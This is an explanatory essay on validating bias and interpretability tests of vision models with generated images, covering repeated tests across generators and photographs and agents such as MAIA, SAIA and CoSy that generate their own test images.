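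Using human judgements as the correct answers can also hide errors. If raters and a classifier both mistake a short-haired woman for a man, the classifier's answer counts as correct. Balakrishnan and colleagues also removed faces whose gender people found ambiguous, which may have excluded some of the hardest faces for classifiers. The effect of hair length could therefore be larger than they measured.

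The adjustment can't include an attribute that nobody listed. If someone notices it later, as with the earrings, the experimenter can have people rate it in the existing images and repeat the analysis, provided the images contain enough variation to estimate its effect.

Some combinations of attributes may be missing. If a set of faces includes no women with beards, a regression can still produce an estimate for them, but only by assuming that a beard affects the classifier's errors on women as it does on men. For a gender classifier, that assumption is almost certainly wrong, because a beard makes a man easier to classify correctly and a woman harder. The experimenter would need pictures of bearded women, since more ratings of the same faces wouldn't help.

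## Repeating the test with other generators and with photographs

Ratings and image statistics detect only the changes that someone thought to look for. An experimenter can also repeat the test with different pictures and compare the measured effects. If the effects are similar, they are less likely to come from errors specific to one set of pictures, but both sets could still share an error.

### What each repetition rules out

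Take the earlier example in which the doctor score doesn't depend on gender but rises by 0.25 if the person wears a tie. Suppose that two editors, A and B, always make the requested change and that both images in each pair come from the same editor. If the traces cancel, the bias formula gives

effect with A − effect with B = Σₖ (*d*ₖᴬ − *d*ₖᴮ)*w*ₖ

Here *d*ₖᴬ and *d*ₖᴮ are the average changes the two editors make to non-target attribute *k*. The result contains only the differences in drift between the editors. The numbers below are fictional, and the true effect of gender is zero in every row.

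| Pictures | Men with ties minus women with ties | Measured effect of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Editor A | 40 points | 0.10 |
| Editor B, trained on similar photographs | 38 points | 0.095 |
| Editor C, which seldom adds ties | 5 points | 0.013 |
| Ordinary photographs of men and women | 40 points | 0.10 |
| Photographs in which nobody wears a tie | 0 points | 0 |

Repeating the test with editor C would reveal a problem, but repeating it with editor B would seem to confirm the wrong answer. Real editors can drift in the same way. All three editors in Seo and colleagues' portrait audit often lightened skin, although they came from different developers.

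The way a generator is used can matter as much as which generator is chosen. When Vendrow and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate plates like those in ImageNet, the apparent effect of grass on plate recognition shrank.

Photographs have no generator trace or editing errors, but they contain the correlations that paired tests are meant to remove. In the fourth row, men wear ties more often than women, so a simple comparison of photographs gives the same false effect as editor A. The two may agree because editor A learned to add ties from photographs like these. If an effect repeats on photographs, that is strong evidence that the generator trace did not cause it, but weak evidence against spillover unless the experimenter also balances the photographs.

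### A repeat with Gemini's pictures

*VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeats part of a large bias test with a second generator and with photographs. The researchers used FLUX to generate people with 167 identities, such as "athletic", "Sikh", "old" and "plumber", each doing 75 activities. They put two pictures side by side and asked vision-language models questions such as which person to hire as a cook. They report the selection frequency, which is how often a model picks an identity when it is one of the options.

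Raj and colleagues repeated the test on five models with 100 pairs of people cooking, which Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated with the same identities as 100 of the FLUX pairs. They describe the patterns as broadly consistent across the two sets. For example, the models rarely chose Chinese or Russian people in either set. They conclude that the biases are not artefacts of a single generator.

This is reasonable evidence that FLUX's peculiarities don't explain everything, but it is weak evidence about any one identity. The results appear only in a chart, without a measure of agreement. The 100 pairs make 200 people, so if the sample covered 50 identities, each would appear four times on average. The result for at least one identity also seems to have changed. With FLUX's pictures, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash differed in how often they chose Argentinians, but with Gemini's pictures the models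 consistently chose them rarely.

The two generators may also depict identities in the same way. Two people checked 1,200 of the FLUX pictures and noted which cues showed the intended identity. Both cited clothing in about 70% of the pictures and objects in about 75%, more often than skin tone. Raj and colleagues deliberately let clothes, lighting and backgrounds vary, because they consider some markers, such as a Sikh man's turban, part of how an identity appears. But if both generators produce a "poor" man in a torn coat, repeating the test can't show whether a model is responding to the man or to the coat.

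### Photographs that gave almost the same numbers

The photographs came from PATA, an existing dataset, and showed men and women from five racial groups cooking or programming. The ten identities, two activities and five models gave 100 selection frequencies to compare with those from generated pictures.

The average difference was only 0.03 percentage points, but this average hides large differences in both directions. In general,

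(root-mean-square difference)² = (average difference)² + variance of the differences

Compared with the photographs, the generated pictures lowered LLaVA-1.6's selection frequencies by an average of 7.3 points and raised DeepSeek-VL2's by 4.4. These shifts and some smaller ones nearly cancelled across all five models, so the mean difference was close to zero. The root-mean-square difference was 9.2 points, almost all of it due to variance around that mean.

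LLaVA-1.6's answers about whom to choose for cooking roles show why this matters:

| Person | Chosen with photographs | Chosen with generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 50% | 0% |
| Black man | 50% | 0% |
| White woman | 50% | 50% |
| White man | 50% | 50% |

LLaVA shows a 50-point gap between Black and White people with generated pictures and no gap with photographs. Its frequencies are all round values such as 25% or 62.5%, which suggests that each is based on few answers, so chance may explain much of this difference. Even so, anyone who tested only generated pictures would have reported a large racial bias that doesn't appear with photographs.

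Another large difference probably comes from a typing error. GPT-5.2 reportedly chose East Asian men for programming roles 3.75% of the time with photographs and 43.75% with generated pictures. The 3.75% is the only one of its frequencies that is not a multiple of 1/48 (43.75% is 21/48). If the photograph figure should also be 43.75%, the average absolute difference across all 100 comparisons falls from 2.9 to 2.5 points.

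With that correction, GPT-5.2's results for photographs and generated pictures match to within 0.01 points in all 20 comparisons, and so do Llama 3.2's. The realism of the generated pictures can't easily explain this. If a model chooses someone 30% of the time in both sets, it will choose that person exactly the same number of times in two independent sets of 48 answers only about 9% of the time, so independent answers would be very unlikely to match in all 40 comparisons.

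The models may have relied on the wording of the question. The answer options named the two identities, so a model could choose between "Black man" and "Hispanic man" without using the picture. Photographs, FLUX images and blank squares would then all give similar results. But exact matches would require very stable answers, and the reported settings allowed answers to vary from run to run. The matches could also come from a mistake in compiling the tables.

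Raj and colleagues tested the influence of names separately by changing the options to "the left person" and "the right person" for a sample of their images. Many identities were selected about as often as before, but some frequencies shifted a lot or reversed, so naming the identities affected at least some answers. This version has errors of its own, because models may confuse left and right. Still, the comparison with photographs would be much more informative if it were repeated in this form, because the models would have to identify the people from the picture.

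Raj and colleagues acknowledge that "completely disentangling generator-induced artifacts from model responses remains an open challenge". They add that photograph collections have biases too. In PATA, they found unintended activities, stock-photo effects and labels that didn't match the pictures.

### Similar accuracy, smaller effects

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) are more confident, writing in *VLBiasBench* that generative models "can adequately replace real images for bias evaluation". Their benchmark has 46,848 pictures generated with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). To check the generated pictures, they replaced pictures in the race and gender tests with FairFace portraits with the same labels, and left the questions unchanged.

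In the multiple-choice test, the accuracy of 15 models changed by an average of 3.4 percentage points for race and 3.0 for gender. For twelve of the models, the average change was about 1.4 points. The other three, all versions of MiniGPT, were 7 to 15 points more accurate with photographs.

These small changes are weak support for the claim, because the questions in this part of the benchmark rely mainly on text. One question describes someone outside a shop trying to book a taxi and asks whether it is suitable for that person to use a phone. The picture shows only who the person is. A model that ignored the picture would be equally accurate with SDXL images and photographs.

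Overall accuracy also averages over the groups whose treatment the benchmark is meant to compare. Here is a fictional example with equally many questions about two groups:

| Pictures | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
| Photographs | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The averages agree exactly, but the bias appears only in the generated pictures.

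In a test that comes closer to comparing effects, Wang and colleagues also asked each model to write a story about the person in the picture, and a program scored the story's sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They measured bias as the gap between the highest and lowest group averages. When they ranked 17 models by this gap, the rankings for photographs and generated pictures were almost identical, with correlations of 0.993 for race and 0.988 for gender.

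The ranges were smaller with photographs. The racial range of the model where it was widest, a version of InstructBLIP, fell from 0.236 to 0.159. A correlation between rankings can't detect this kind of change, because the order would stay the same if every model's range fell by a third.

Wang and colleagues repeated the story test with pictures from two newer generators as well. Adding up the ranges of the 15 models that took part in every version gives the following changes relative to SDXL:

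| Pictures | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | less than +1% | +5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | +5% | −4% |
| FairFace photographs | −32% | −23% |

The results from the three generators are very similar to one another but differ from the results with photographs. Someone who repeated the test only with other generators would have had no reason to doubt the size of the effects.

The generator traces aren't necessarily responsible. FairFace consists mostly of simple portraits, while many of the SDXL pictures show people doing things in detailed settings. Wang and colleagues suggest that plain portraits lead to smaller differences between the stories. There may also be spillover if the generators tend to put some groups in poorer surroundings, which could make the stories about those groups sadder. If cropping the generated pictures to the face reduced the ranges to the level of the photographs,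 the settings would be the likely cause, and the traces would matter little.

Chance may also contribute to the reductions seen with photographs, because that comparison used about 10% of the questions. Sampling 10% of the SDXL test, without changing the generator, lowered the total gender range by 10% but left the race range almost unchanged, so the reduction for race is better supported than the one for gender. The models were also tested on the same pictures, so an unrepresentative sample could shift many of their results in the same direction.

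Wang and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to cluttered, real-world scenes. Their results support using generated pictures to rank models by bias, at least for simple portraits and for models mostly from 2023, but not to estimate how large a model's bias is.

### Changing the editor or the judge

A test of explanations also depends on the program that scores the answers. Ding and colleagues ran EDCT-Bench on Gemini 2.5 Flash with two image editors and two language models. The table gives the share of responses consistent with the edited picture, with 95% intervals in brackets.

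| Language model | Edited with Gemini 3 Pro Image | Edited with FLUX.2 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.61 (0.56–0.67) | 0.60 (0.55–0.65) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.53 (0.47–0.59) | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) |

Changing the editor moved the score by 0.01, and changing the language model moved it by 0.06 to 0.08. The language model both judged the responses and used the subject model's explanation to choose which features to edit. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been a stricter judge, or it may have chosen features that led to harder tests. Having both language models judge the same responses would distinguish between these possibilities.

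On a second scale, which gives partial credit, the editor made more difference than on the first. With Qwen3-235B, the score was 0.65 for Gemini's edits and 0.60 for FLUX's. With GPT-5.2, it was 0.57 for Gemini's and 0.56 for FLUX's. Ding and colleagues therefore say only that the language model mattered more in most comparisons.

The scores also vary when nothing in the set-up changes. Over five runs with the same configuration, the share of consistent responses had a standard deviation of 0.036. If the other configurations vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

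√2 × 0.036 ≈ 0.05

A measured difference of 0.08 is then suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the editors differ. A difference of 0.01 doesn't establish that they are interchangeable either, since it could easily occur when the true difference is 0.05.

The editors may look more alike than they are because Ding and colleagues exclude edits that fail their automatic check of where the picture changed. If one editor fails this check more often on crowded scenes, the editors' scores are based on different selections of pictures. The average scores can also match when the failures are on different questions, as happened with the selection frequencies. An experimenter can check for both problems by comparing the results question by question, using only the edits that succeeded with both editors.

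### Comparing the effects themselves

A repeat is most useful when the experimenter estimates the target attribute's effect separately in each set of pictures and reports the difference with an interval. The fictional vase detector's score rose by 0.38 when flowers appeared in generated pictures and by 0.30 when they appeared in photographs. Suppose each estimate comes from *n* independent pairs, and the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the gap between the two effects is

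0.2 × √(2/*n*)

With 100 pairs of each type, the standard error of the gap between the two estimates is 0.028, so the 95% interval for the gap of 0.08 runs from about 0.02 to 0.14. The generated pictures seem to exaggerate the effect, but by an uncertain amount. If the two estimates had been equal, the interval would have run from about −0.06 to 0.06, and the experimenter still couldn't claim close agreement. Narrowing the interval to 0.02 on either side takes about 770 pairs of each type.

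For flowers, glasses or ties, the experimenter can make real pairs by photographing the same scene with and without the object. A tripod and constant lighting keep most of the other attributes the same, and neither picture has a generator trace. Even 100 such pairs would take some work, but they avoid the natural correlations in collected photographs. If the detector responds less to real flowers than to generated ones, the pairs can also help locate the drift. The experimenter can use an editor to add flowers to the photographs of empty vases, then compare each edited picture with the photograph of the same vase holding real flowers.

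An experimenter cannot photograph the same person on the same day with a different race or age. The photographs have to show different people or different times, and the experimenter must balance or adjust for hair, clothing, expression and setting. If the results then differ from those for generated images, the difference is hard to interpret. For example, Hausladen and colleagues found an age pattern in CLIP's competence scores for generated images of Black women, but the pattern was much less clear in photographs. Photographs of the same people taken years apart, with similar poses and lighting, could help show whether the generator was responsible.

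## Agents that generate their own test images

In most of the tests described so far, the experimenter decided in advance which attribute to change, so the test could miss a model's reliance on an attribute nobody had thought of. Some researchers now leave the search for such attributes to an agent, here a language model that writes and runs small programs, reads the results and decides what to try next. The agent chooses the attribute, writes the prompts and judges whether the scores support its conclusion. The process can involve thousands of images that nobody looks at, so the agent has to detect drift itself.

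### MAIA and its faulty tools

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an early agent of this kind. It used the vision-language model GPT-4V, mainly to describe neurons, the individual units inside a vision model. A neuron outputs a number, called its activation, which is higher for some images than for others.

MAIA could retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs that most activated a neuron, generate pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and edit them with InstructPix2Pix. If the top photographs showed bow ties, for example, it could generate a bow tie on a child and another on a pet to test whether the wearer affected the neuron's response. It could also have a second copy of GPT-4V, which wasn't given the current hypothesis, describe the pictures. Rott Shaham and colleagues added this tool to limit confirmation bias.

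The image tools sometimes failed to produce what MAIA requested. The editor performed poorly on unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and the generator often gave an attribute to the wrong object. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that these errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong conclusion. The researchers told MAIA to request replacements instead of removals, which prevented some failures. They report better descriptions with a stronger generator, DALL-E 3, although their figures show the gain for only two of the three vision models.

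MAIA could also go wrong when the tools worked. In one case, a generated underwater scene activated a neuron more than any of the photographs had, and MAIA stopped testing and described the neuron in terms specific to that picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that people still need to supervise the agent, and that its failure to find a problem is not evidence that there is none.

### How SAIA checks its conclusions

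Li and colleagues developed a successor, SAIA, which found the classroom and crosswalk reliances in CLIP and YOLOv8. It runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and adds a check to the loop:

1. The agent proposes attributes that might affect the subject model's score, often after looking at photographs that score highly.
2. It generates or edits images to test these hypotheses and reads the scores.
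3. It revises the hypotheses and repeats the tests until it reaches a conclusion.
4. It checks the conclusion on 20 new images from the generator FLUX.1-dev, ten of which should score high if the conclusion is right and ten low.
5. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent examines the 20 images with their prompts and scores, and starts another round.

Li and colleagues allow up to ten rounds, but most runs end after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3.

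In one run, SAIA first concluded that a teddy-bear detector relied on educational settings. When it checked this, some pictures of such settings scored low, and the highest scores came from pictures of a child playing with the bear. The agent's next hypothesis was therefore that the detector relied on interaction with a child. It could separate the two attributes because some of the generated classrooms had no child in them.

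To compare SAIA with other methods, Li and colleagues use a predictiveness score. They generate another 20 images of these two kinds and apply a threshold to the subject model's output:

predictiveness = (number of images on the expected side of the threshold) / 20

A description unrelated to the model's behaviour should score around 50%. With only twenty images, it would score 70% or more by chance about 6% of the time. Over ten independent attempts, the probability of reaching 70% at least once is about 45%. An agent that keeps revising until a check succeeds can succeed by luck, so the final score should be computed on new images, as Li and colleagues appear to have done.

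### 130 models with known reliances

A description can be predictive without being correct, so Li and colleagues also tested SAIA on their benchmark of 130 models with known reliances. The reliances are of 18 types: two genders, two age groups, five colours, two materials, six settings and the state of an object, such as an open umbrella. In 30 of the models, the reliance reverses a common association. One of these, an apron detector, responds more strongly to aprons on men.

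Li and colleagues tested a strong penalty (0.9) and a weak one (0.5) for when the attribute is missing. They write that the score is multiplied by this number and that a higher number means stronger reliance, which can't both be true. Their results fit reductions of 90% and 50%, which would lower a score of 0.80 to 0.08 and 0.40.

SAIA's predictiveness rose over successive rounds and exceeded that of all three comparison methods. The first only described the highest-scoring photographs, the second was a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model as SAIA, and the third ran ten such agents and kept the best answer. GPT-4 also judged which of two descriptions was closer to the planted reliance. When the reliance was strong, it preferred SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons. This is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no preference.

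Another ten models relied on two attributes. SAIA identified both in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five that accepted either. The MAIA-style agent never identified both. SAIA was wrong about a bench detector that accepted either wooden benches or benches on a beach. It concluded that the detector preferred traditional park benches in natural settings, presumably because park benches are often wooden.

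The planted attributes are less certain than they seem because another model detects them. SigLIP, which matches images with text much as CLIP does, detects most attributes, and a classifier trained on FairFace detects age and gender. A tie detector "that relies on men" therefore relies on whatever this classifier labels as male. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that a different classifier trained on FairFace misclassified women with short hair more often than women with long hair. If SAIA's classifier does the same, the tie detector will also give high scores to some short-haired women. An agent that reported short hair would then be partly right about the detector's behaviour, but a judge comparing its answer with the planted label would mark it wrong. The predictiveness score avoids this problem because it uses the subject model's actual output.

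### Two experiments with a faulty generator

Li and colleagues acknowledge that generators are biased, but argue that the self-check helps the agent handle these biases. They tested this by tampering with the generator in two ways.

First, they replaced the agent's prompt with an empty one in half of its calls to the generator, which then drew something unrelated. The agent detected the problem in 80% of these trials, either while testing hypotheses or during the self-check, and ignored the pictures or changed its approach. When a prompt fails, the agent often edits one of the high-scoring photographs. Li and colleagues don't report how often the agent flagged a failure when the prompt was intact, or how much the failures it missed affected its conclusions.

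The second experiment used the tie detector that relied on men. Li and colleagues replaced "a person" in the agent's prompts with "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases, and with "a woman" in the rest. The agent found the reliance at every setting, but it needed more rounds when the generator produced mostly men.

The scores the agent sees may explain this. Suppose the detector gives 0.80 to a man wearing a tie and 0.08 to a woman wearing one. If the generator draws only women for "a person wearing a tie", the agent sees scores of 0.08 for pictures with a clearly visible tie and has to explain them. If it draws only men, the agent sees 0.80 each time, as it would with a detector that doesn't rely on gender, and will find the reliance only if it thinks to ask for a woman. Li and colleagues found that the unmodified generator almost always drew a man for this prompt, so the second case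 is the usual one.

Li and colleagues changed only the phrase "a person", so the agent could still get an image of a woman wearing a tie by asking for "a woman wearing a tie". SAIA's success shows that it can overcome a skewed default, at least with this one detector. A harder test would change a second attribute along with the requested one, for example by placing every man in an office and every woman in a park. The agent could then request either gender and still not know whether the detector responded to the person or the place. Neither experiment tests such spillover, which is common when attributes correlate in the generator's training images.

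Li and colleagues included the reversed associations partly because of the generator's default. SAIA's descriptions of models with these associations were less predictive, though they improved with more rounds. Li and colleagues think the language model's expectations narrowed the hypotheses it considered and led to confirmation bias. The generator may also have contributed, because it has more difficulty drawing unusual combinations.

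### When the check shares the error

An agent can notice an unrelated picture because the picture doesn't match the prompt and its score is usually not what the hypothesis predicts. The agent may miss spillover, because the picture contains everything it asked for and the extra, unrequested attribute can push the score in the direction it expects.

For example, suppose a vase detector gives high scores to ceramic vases and low scores to glass ones, whether or not they hold flowers. The agent wrongly concludes that it relies on flowers. Let *p*₁ be the share of ceramic vases among the generated pictures with flowers, and *p*₀ the share among those without. The wrong conclusion then has an expected predictiveness of

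[ *p*₁ + (1 − *p*₀) ] / 2

If the generator draws ceramic vases in half of the pictures with flowers and half of those without, the expected predictiveness is 50%, and the agent will probably start another round. If it draws them in 90% of the pictures with flowers and 10% of those without, the expected predictiveness is 90%, and the agent will probably stop and report flowers.

The check is circular here because the images that led to the wrong conclusion and the images used to test it come from the same generator. Requesting varied pictures, as SAIA's check does, helps only if the vase's material varies too. The agent could separate the effect of the material from that of the flowers by requesting ceramic and glass vases, each with and without flowers. But it would first have to identify the material as a possible cause, and the generator would have to produce the requested combinations.

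The predictiveness scores may be somewhat more independent than the check inside the loop. SAIA's tool list describes DALL-E 3 as "used for the evaluation", which could mean it generated the images for the final scores. If so, an error peculiar to FLUX would lower the final score, but an association both generators had learned would not.

Li and colleagues also tested five of SAIA's conclusions about CLIP and YOLOv8 on photographs with and without the relevant attribute. The table gives average scores with the attribute, then without it.

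| Model and object | Generated: with / without | Gap | Photographs: with / without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.07 | 0.42 |

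All five differences have the same sign in both sets, which Li and colleagues call strong support for the agreement between generated and real images. It is good evidence that the conclusions don't depend entirely on traces left by the generator. The sizes of the differences agree much less. CLIP's gaps shrank with photographs, and the one for wine glasses almost disappeared, while YOLOv8's gaps grew. Li and colleagues don't report how many photographs they used or whether the two groups were otherwise similar. For instance, pedestrians on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera and easier to detect than other pedestrians.

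### CoSy and the scoring of neuron descriptions

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use generated images to score descriptions that other methods have produced. If a description such as "submarine" is right, pictures of submarines should activate the neuron more than other pictures do. CoSy typically generates 50 images from the description with Stable Diffusion XL and compares them with a varied set of photographs. One of its two scores is the AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph. The other expresses the difference in average activation in standard deviations:

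mean activation difference = (mean for generated images − mean for photographs) / (standard deviation for photographs)

Both scores compare generated images with photographs, so a neuron's response to artifacts left by the generator counts as a response to the described content. If a neuron responded only to the smooth grain of generated images, any description of it could score well.

Kopf and colleagues examined this in two ways. First, for each of 50 object classes, they compared 50 generated images with photographs, using four classifiers trained on ImageNet. They measured the activation of each class's output neuron, whose correct description is the class name. Generated images activated these neurons slightly more than photographs did, but the distributions overlapped heavily. They consider the difference too small to affect the framework.

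They then compared the scores of correct and randomly chosen class names. The correct names averaged AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 and the random ones 0.44 to 0.52. If generated images had raised activations in general, the random names would have scored well above 0.5, so these neurons don't seem to share a strong response to the trace. However, individual results for random names varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.24. The test also covered only output neurons, while CoSy mostly scores neurons deeper in the model, some of which may respond to texture or grain.

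A description that is almost right is harder to catch than a random name or the unrelated pictures from an empty prompt. If a neuron responds to open water, and nearly every generated submarine is in the sea, "submarine" will score close to 1. Kopf and colleagues' usual prompt asks for a close-up, which may remove some of the surroundings. Their stability test doesn't address the problem. They repeated the generation from ten different starting points for six classes and got almost identical AUROCs, as one would expect if the generator added the same surroundings each time. Scoring "water" and "ship" alongside "submarine" would be more informative.

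CoSy can also give a low score to a correct description because the generator can't draw it. MILAN, a method whose descriptions include "white areas" and "similar patterns", had average AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.65. Kopf and colleagues write that the difficulty of drawing such phrases probably contributed a lot to these low scores. They acknowledge that generators handle abstract concepts badly and may not have been trained on some other concepts, and they suggest using more specialised generators. They also argue that the difficulty is partly due to poor descriptions, because people should be able to understand a description. This is a fair objection to "similar patterns", but "white areas" is easy to understand and could correctly describe a neuron that responds to pale regions.

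The evaluation is more circular when the method that proposes a description also uses generated images. In *LINE* (2026), a language model repeatedly proposes descriptions of a neuron, an image generator draws them, and CoSy scores the resulting description on more generated images. If both generators put submarines in the sea, LINE can choose "submarine" for a neuron that responds to water, and CoSy will then give that description a high score.

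Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, recommend a human check. Their method reduces a classifier's internal concepts to a few dozen, few enough for an agent to name by generating or editing images and for a person to then review. They point out that even when a name is correct, the classifier may rely on that concept for the wrong reason. To catch spillover, the reviewer would also have to look at the generated images, because you can't tell from the name "submarine" that they also contain water.
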